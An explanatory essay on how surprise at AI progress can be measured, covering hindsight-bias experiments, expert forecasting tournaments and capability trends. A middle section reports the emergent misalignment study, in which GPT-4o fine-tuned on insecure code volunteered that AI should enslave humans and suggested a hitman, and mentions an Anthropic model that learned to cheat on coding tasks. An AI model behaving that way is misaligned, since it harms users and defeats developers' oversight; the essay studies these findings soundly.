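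One possible explanation for why larger models predict reading times less well was that they had memorised the test passages. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained new models on text that barely overlapped with the passages, and the larger ones still predicted reading times less well. The effect became stronger when they deliberately trained the models on the passages, so memorisation can exaggerate the effect but is not needed to produce it. Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They found that the best predictors of reading times are models whose probabilities resemble simple counts of short word sequences. Large models learn much more complicated patterns, which seem to have less effect on how long readers look at a word.

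*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated next-word probabilities from the intermediate layers of large models instead of the final layer. These probabilities fit human data at least as well as those from small models. Large models may therefore form something close to human expectations, then replace them with more accurate ones in later layers.

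The effect also depends on the text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same data. The larger models were better at predicting people's reading times for a detective novel. But for encyclopedia-style passages, the smallest model improved the prediction of total reading time more than three times as much as the largest did.

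Reading a word is very different from judging a scientific result, and most of these readers were not specialists. But Oh and Linzen describe a similar pattern for experts. Some extra training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict how specialists in those subjects read, but too much made the predictions worse. To reproduce a specialist's surprise, a model apparently needs about as much knowledge as the specialist has, just as Maia needs a separate version for each level of chess player.

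### Computing surprise at AI results

None of these studies computed surprise at what an AI system had achieved. A researcher could try it by taking a model whose training ended before a result and asking for the probability that an AI system would achieve it by that date. The model would have some advantages over a person because its training data would not include the outcome and the researcher could repeat the question as often as necessary. Its estimates would also stay the same from year to year, so the scale would not drift as people get used to progress.

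But a fixed model also goes out of date. A model trained in 2023 might assign low probability to most of the AI results of 2026, whether progress had jumped or followed its trend. Retraining the model each year would solve that problem but bring back the drift. The training data would also include what experts had written about the limits of machines, and if those experts were wrong, the model could produce the same false alarm.

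## Experiments on hindsight and on surprise recorded in advance

Unlike a language model trained before a result came out, experts usually know the result by the time they describe their surprise, and that knowledge may already have changed what they think they expected. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have studied it for fifty years. Their experiments suggest that asking people what they expect before they learn the result avoids it.

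### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured the bias in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

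Students rated each of the 24 endings that Fischhoff tested as more likely if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version of the Gurkha experiment, students who read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and students told that the British had won gave them 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised estimates of their chances from 21% to 38%. The students also reinterpreted the evidence. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

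Some of this effect could be sensible learning, since people can infer something from a British victory about how such wars go. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The endings still raised the probabilities by 9.2 points. When he asked 94 more students to guess what uninformed students had answered, the increase was 8.7 points. People could not set the ending aside, and they assumed that others would have expected it too.

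In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied memories of real forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Events they had called very unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied, so the trips had held real surprises for them. But they remembered almost none of these surprises as events they had thought unlikely.

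Most later attempts to replicate the 1975 work have found the bias. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports close replications of two classic experiments. Its replication of Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 people, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than is usual for this bias. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists that success alongside two failures from 2024 and 2025.

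### Reactions to scientific results

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied hindsight about the results of experiments. In one example, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether the virgin rat starts to behave like a mother. Slovic and Fischhoff told some participants how the first rat injected had behaved. They asked others, who did not know, to suppose that it had behaved that way. Both groups then estimated how likely further rats were to behave the same way.

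The two groups had the same information, but those who thought the result had really happened were more confident that it would happen again. Asking people to explain how the experiment could have turned out differently reduced the gap but did not remove it. The 2021 replication, with 608 people, found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, so the average person who thought the result had happened was more confident than about 66% of those who were only supposing it.

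This matters for AI because experts who hear that a program has solved a problem may immediately find its success natural and expect it to solve similar problems. They will then report little surprise, even if they would have bet heavily against the program an hour earlier.

### Whether expertise protects

The largest meta-analysis of the early research, by Guilbault and colleagues in 2004, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This effect is modest, and ordinary variation can easily hide it in any one person. It is still a problem in a survey of experts because it pushes most answers in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

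The evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. A 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller bias in people who were familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues found that expertise did not reliably reduce it. Experts do show the bias. In 1981 Arkes and colleagues gave 75 practising physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses. Physicians who were told that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct gave it a far higher probability than those who were told nothing.

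Physicians at least see many similar cases and often learn whether they were right. Specialists reacting to a new AI system have had much less such practice, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Hidden surprises and manufactured ones

Fischhoff's figures give a rough estimate of how much hindsight reduces reported surprise. Across his 24 endings, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If an expert would have given a result a 5% probability beforehand, doubling the odds raises that to about 9.5% and lowers the surprisal from 4.3 bits to 3.4. The loss is about one bit for any improbable event. A researcher who counts experts as surprised when they remember giving a probability below 10% would miss a result to which they had given 6%, because they would now remember about 11%.

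In Fischhoff's data, the odds participants gave to the least likely endings shifted the most, by up to a factor of 3.5. Some of that may be regression to the mean, but if the pattern is real, hindsight most reduces the strongest surprises, which are the ones people hope will reveal a capability jump.

The way a result is described can instead increase surprise. If surprise depends on how hard an outcome is to explain, as Foster and Keane argue in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, leaving out the explanation makes a result more surprising. For example, a short account of one experiment might say that researchers taught an AI to write code and it began to praise Hitler. A fuller account would say that they trained it on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without telling them, and that it then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set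 of questions picked to show the effect. Both accounts are accurate, but the shorter one will surprise more people, and part of their surprise will come from what it leaves out.

### The emergent misalignment survey

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best example so far of researchers measuring surprise at an AI result before announcing it. The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its output also included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and the suggestion of a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The team called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves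 in ways that its developers did not want, without a user asking for it.

The intent behind the flawed code seems to matter. When users in the training examples asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

The researchers nearly missed the effect. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, has written that he happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values and was surprised by its low answer. A colleague suggested testing whether the answer was true. One of the questions that exposed the problem, in its final wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and the effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000. Experts can't be surprised by a behaviour that nobody has seen, and finding this one depended on a few lucky choices.

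Before publishing in February 2025, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The respondents saw a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Mixing them was important because a direct question such as "could training on insecure code make a model praise Hitler?" would give the answer away. According to Owain Evans, who led the project, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

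After publication, many people on Twitter said that they had expected it. When one of them called the result straightforward, Evans replied by describing the survey. Another commentator had made an earlier prediction, but only that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways, and he admitted that the result still surprised him.

This looks like hindsight bias but doesn't prove it. As far as anyone knows, the people who claimed foresight on Twitter were not the people who took the survey. Some may really have expected something similar, and people who find a result obvious are more likely to post about it than people who don't. To measure the bias directly, the team could have shown the list to a second group who already knew the results and asked them to rate it as they would have before learning them. Fischhoff's second experiment had much the same design.

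### What is public about the survey

Evans has publicly described how the survey worked and its overall result. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called it "a little survey". He did not say in the announcement or the interview how many researchers took part, how the team chose them, how many declined or what scores the participants gave. The *Nature* article says only that the initial findings surprised researchers in the field.

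The most serious gap is probably the missing scores for the invented findings. If respondents rated the real results 9 out of 10 for surprise and the invented ones 4, the survey shows that they expected something quite different. It shows only that they found all the results strange if they rated everything about 8. A fair comparison would also need invented results as specific as the real ones. "The model names Hitler as a dinner guest" is less probable than "the model becomes less honest" because it is more specific.

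The published *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* article contains a second, small sample of reactions, this time from people who knew the result. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another wrote in the first round that the paper studied "an unexpected generalisation effect", but argued in the second round that the result wasn't surprising. The referee's reason was that earlier work had found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, and narrow training could disturb this direction and so affect behaviour everywhere.

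Betley and colleagues answered that refusal is a separate matter, because a model that no longer refuses will help users who ask for something harmful, while theirs volunteered harmful ideas to users who hadn't asked for any. The referee's change of tone is consistent with explanations reducing surprise, although the argument might have convinced the referee on its merits. The explanation also came after the result. As far as Evans knows, nobody had used this or any other theory to predict the effect before February 2025.

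### Surprise at selected examples

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The main figure of 20% comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team selected these after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. If the survey described the most lurid answers without saying how often they occurred, respondents were reacting to something more extreme than the typical result.

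*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* shows how ordinary the model's typical answer can be. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a copy trained for the paper replied that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory.

A commenter on a follow-up by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, makes a more damaging version of the objection. The commenter notes that the rate on the pre-registered questions, 5.7%, is barely higher than the 5.2% for a comparison model that the team had trained only to stop refusing requests. On this reading, the results on the pre-registered questions are little evidence of an effect specific to insecure code.

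When a referee made a similar criticism, Betley and colleagues replied that they had included the pre-registered questions to show that the effect was not limited to the original eight, and that its exact size mattered less than its existence. They also pointed to differences on two larger published tests and to much higher rates on the pre-registered questions in a newer model, GPT-4.1.

The table shows how much the rate varies with the model, the training data and the questions.

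| Model | Extra training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 pre-registered | About 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 8 selected | About 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 8 selected | About 6% |
| Open models of up to 32 billion parameters | Harmful advice | 8 selected | Up to 40% |

The last row comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports. They found the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. The same commenter objected that the step from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is much shorter than the step from code to murder. The researchers replied that the step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone kill their husband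 is still a long one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* would count only a general change of character. It would exclude a model trained on risky financial advice that answers "what is your wish?" with a stock tip, because that model has only learned its training material too strongly.

Schreiber and Goldstein's replication deals with the selection problem best, because they wrote a new test of 240 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than a copy trained on secure code, by 13 percentage points on this test and by 23 on a test of deception. So the effect in GPT-4o did not depend on the original eight questions. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early often prevented the effect while keeping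 most of the coding skill.

The survey respondents were therefore right to regard the result as news, since the effect is real and no one had predicted it. However, most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not turn malicious, so a little bad training does not have this effect on every model. A later Anthropic study, which Evans describes in the interview, is more worrying in practice because it found similar misbehaviour in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training close to the company's normal process.

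### Collecting forecasts before results

Social scientists have begun to collect predictions of results routinely, as Evans's team did once. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Science* that researchers should collect forecasts before running a study or releasing its findings, and they later built a website for doing so. One of their reasons was hindsight bias. With forecasts on record, a researcher can answer the complaint that everyone already knew the result. A study that finds no effect also becomes more interesting if experts had predicted a large one.

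DellaVigna and Pope paid about 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately under different incentives, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard the workers would work under 15 of them. The average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts. More senior or more cited experts did no better than others. The experts beat students and online workers at predicting the amount of effort, but not at ranking the incentives from best to worst.

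The 96% figure means that a single expert will often be surprised by a result that the experts as a group had roughly predicted. A famous specialist's astonishment may show only that their forecast was far from the average, and fame does not seem to make forecasts any better. The gap between a result and the average forecast is a much steadier measure of surprise, and forecasting tournaments use it for AI progress.

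To collect advance forecasts, however, the researcher has to think of the possible results in time and keep the real one secret until the forecasts are in. This is easier for a planned experiment than for a discovery like Betley's, where the team could list the possible results only after finding the effect.

### Surprising results replicate less often

Recording surprise in advance makes it a more reliable measure of what experts believed, but a result that surprised them may still be false. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The original effects that the group rated as more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24.

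That correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in whether a study replicated. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication somewhat better. But the correlation's direction is what Bayes' rule implies, because an effect that experts thought unlikely needs stronger evidence to become probable, and journals have often published surprising effects on the same strength of evidence as unsurprising ones. When researchers later bet on which of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* would replicate, the market prices were generally higher for the ones that did.

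The same caution applies to a surprising AI result until other groups have repeated it on new material. Other groups have replicated emergent misalignment this way in GPT-4o, but failed to replicate it in most of the open models trained on insecure code.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

If people now find emergent misalignment obvious, they should be able to predict which training data will cause it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction, although its forecasters are AI systems. It has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, beyond the drift that harmless training produces. The researchers then trained the models and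 measured the results with multiple-choice questions.

The leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. Their score measures how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.50, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. They probably had the 2025 findings in their training data, so knowing about emergent misalignment in general did not help them much with new cases. Human experts might do better, but the study did not test any.

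Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into parts. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how consistently the data pushes towards the misbehaviour being forecast, and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines those ratings with how often this misbehaviour has appeared in other training runs and how often the model to be trained already shows it. This forecaster scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from and on new datasets.

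The comparison also shows how miscalibration creates false surprise. When the researchers gave one leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same four pieces of information, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, at 0.785. But its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.206, against 0.134 for the formula. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so predicting 22% every time would have given a lower error than the model's, about 0.17. Anyone who measured surprise with GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities would have recorded many surprises caused by its poor calibration.

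These forecasts have only been tested on small datasets and multiple-choice answers, and every question names the misbehaviour to be predicted. Nobody could have written such a question about the insecure-code model before Betley's team saw what it did. Chen and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, and testing the method by hiding some kinds of misbehaviour from the forecaster during training.

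## How well experts forecast AI progress

Forecasting tournaments collect forecasts on many questions, so researchers can calculate the surprisal of each result. Several groups have forecast AI progress this way, and the same results surprised some groups much more than others.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated and revised them again in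 mixed groups. The organisers rewarded accuracy and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI performance: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the date of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The table adds the surprisal.

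| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

Both groups forecast the same AI systems, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the forecasters. Asking people how surprised they felt would have hidden much of this difference. For Olympiad gold, the contrast formula for felt surprise (maximum 1) gives 0.87 for the experts and 0.97 for the superforecasters. Both groups would probably have called the result astonishing, although the experts had thought it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

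All four surprises came from the rapid improvement of large language models, so they may reflect a single misjudgement.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology in general. That optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

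Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. This comparison covers all 38 questions, and many of them concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where both rules do well. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

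Forecasters can learn to correct their underestimates of AI progress if they get regular feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, the forecasts of both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters were far too low. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

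Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about AI progress and sometimes too pessimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' forecasts from a 2016 survey and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters.

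| Measure | When forecasting | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

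The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high and the one for OSWorld too low, but Cybench was the only benchmark forecast off by 20 percentage points or more. Epoch AI suspects, from the reasons people gave, that some thought Cybench's hacking tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Those forecasters were wrong about what companies would disclose, so their surprise is little evidence of what the systems could do.

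The biggest forecasting error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, and actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high", which OpenAI did.

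Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81%, so as a group these forecasters were well calibrated on benchmarks. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

The tournament's organisers sought people with established expertise or a forecasting record, whereas AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were volunteers who already followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

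AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. This suggests that the group's success in 2025 was not just a result of always expecting fast progress in a year when progress was fast. However, their task was easier than the tournament's. They forecast one year ahead and saw recent scores, whereas the tournament's participants forecast almost three years ahead, starting before ChatGPT's release. These differences probably explain part of the gap in accuracy, so the comparison does not prove that newsletter readers are better forecasters than established experts.

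During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual year-end score, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Whether the result was better or worse than the median forecast therefore depended on a difference of a few weeks in when people answered.

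### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel for new AI forecasts every month, and it plans to continue through 2028. The panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. As in the tournament, the organisers chose the experts largely for their standing in their fields.

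Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and ordinary progress can look dramatic on a test that small. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems.

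The panel's forecasts were also too low on FrontierMath, where the result depended less on a few problems. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, which almost exactly matched AI Digest's median forecast but exceeded most of the panel's forecasts for a year later. It reached 94% by September 2026.

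Todd's wider review found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. They have inside information about coming systems, but also a commercial reason to promise rapid progress. Forecasters who expect every advance to come soon are seldom surprised by one, so a lack of surprise among company leaders is weak evidence that nothing unusual has happened.

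By the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters had also come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

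The superforecasters also expected AI to improve quickly at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a standard test by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on that test.

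### A question that people misread

The institute asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid", in December 2030, as the best description of AI progress up to then. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The experts' answer of 23% became one of the panel's most quoted results, but it was quoted as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, which the institute had not asked for.

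These questions have different answers, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and otherwise 20%, because some members will misjudge it. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the squared-error scoring used here, an expert with a 23% belief should therefore answer 36%. But probably few people worked this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question instead, so it is unclear what the average of 23% represents.

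The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". It defended the original question because researchers can score a prediction about votes, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings. That is reasonable, but a predicted share of votes can't be converted into surprisal, so if progress turns out to be rapid, it would be wrong to report 2.1 bits of expert surprise (−log₂ 0.23).

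### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it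 a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This was the largest of several revisions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were somewhat more confident in them. Under conservation of expected evidence, forecasters who expect their next revision to go in the same direction as the last should adjust their forecast now.

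On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop.

The AI Futures Project's surprise is better evidence of a capability jump than the superforecasters' surprise at Olympiad gold. Its members already expected fast progress, followed the data closely and had published their probabilities a few months earlier, so an outdated view of AI probably doesn't explain their surprise. But they were surprised by an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. A speed-up near 1.3 would have been much less improbable under the AI Futures Project's model. The model may also have been wrong about how AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for its failure and reached no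 strong conclusion.

### The slowdown that experts did not expect

Experts have also greatly overestimated AI. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

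The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the tasks they still believed it had saved them 20%. Timing the work showed that AI had slowed them down. Although they were experts who had used the tools for hours, they hadn't noticed the slowdown, so it couldn't surprise them until someone measured it.

The slowdown result soon became outdated, and it had not shown that AI coding tools were useless in general. METR (2026) reported a follow-up using tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, but METR thinks AI probably sped up the work by then.

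The true benefit may well be larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as saying that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* reports that between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

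The experts' error in 2025 was therefore partly one of timing and setting. They may have been thinking of typical programmers, or of benchmark scores, when they forecast AI's effect on people who knew their own code extremely well. The same experts could underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how much the systems will help at work, so whether results are better or worse than they expected depends on what is measured.

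### Comparing results with the trend

Suppose a group of experts gives a 10% probability to advances that happen 40% of the time. Ordinary progress will then surprise the group in 40% of cases. Even if a capability jump always surprises it, a surprise multiplies the odds that one has occurred by only 2.5, which raises a 5% base rate to about 12%. The surprise therefore mainly measures the group's calibration.

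Trend residuals avoid this problem because they compare a result with earlier results rather than with beliefs. Extrapolating from past trends has worked well in other fields. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) cites a long-term study in which political experts made worse predictions than crude statistical extrapolation. It also notes that progress in computer hardware, solar energy and some areas of AI had been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

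METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It defines an AI system's "time horizon" as the length of the longest tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon for 50% success had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025.

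When the expert panel's eighth wave began on 20 April 2026, the best horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. If that horizon grows at the same rates, the two trends give very different values for the end of the year:

- doubling every 210 days: 1.5 × 2^(255/210) ≈ 3.5 hours
- doubling every 135 days: 1.5 × 2^(255/135) ≈ 5.6 hours

The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Both forecasts were in line with the older, slower trend, though the forecasters may not have used that trend to calculate them. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. It had taken less than three weeks to come close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

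Mythos's lead over the faster trend is smaller but still substantial. That trend gives about 1.6 hours for 8 May, which puts Mythos roughly four months ahead. Part of this lead is an artefact, because the best score stays flat between releases and rises suddenly when a strong new model appears. We can distinguish a jump from an ordinary step only by checking whether later models stay above the trend line.

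Surprise and the trend residual can even have opposite signs. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that AI systems would be completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. They weren't, and he found no very large jumps that year. Anyone who had accepted those arguments would have been disappointed, even though progress on this measure was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

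Extrapolation requires judgement too. Todd explains that many of his early forecasts were too low because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he chose values halfway between it and the slower one. Scores with a maximum of 100% can't keep rising at the same rate, and 15 problems are too few to establish a trend. An analyst who picks the starting date after seeing the result can make the residual look large or small, so it is best to fix the method in advance, as forecasters do with their probabilities.

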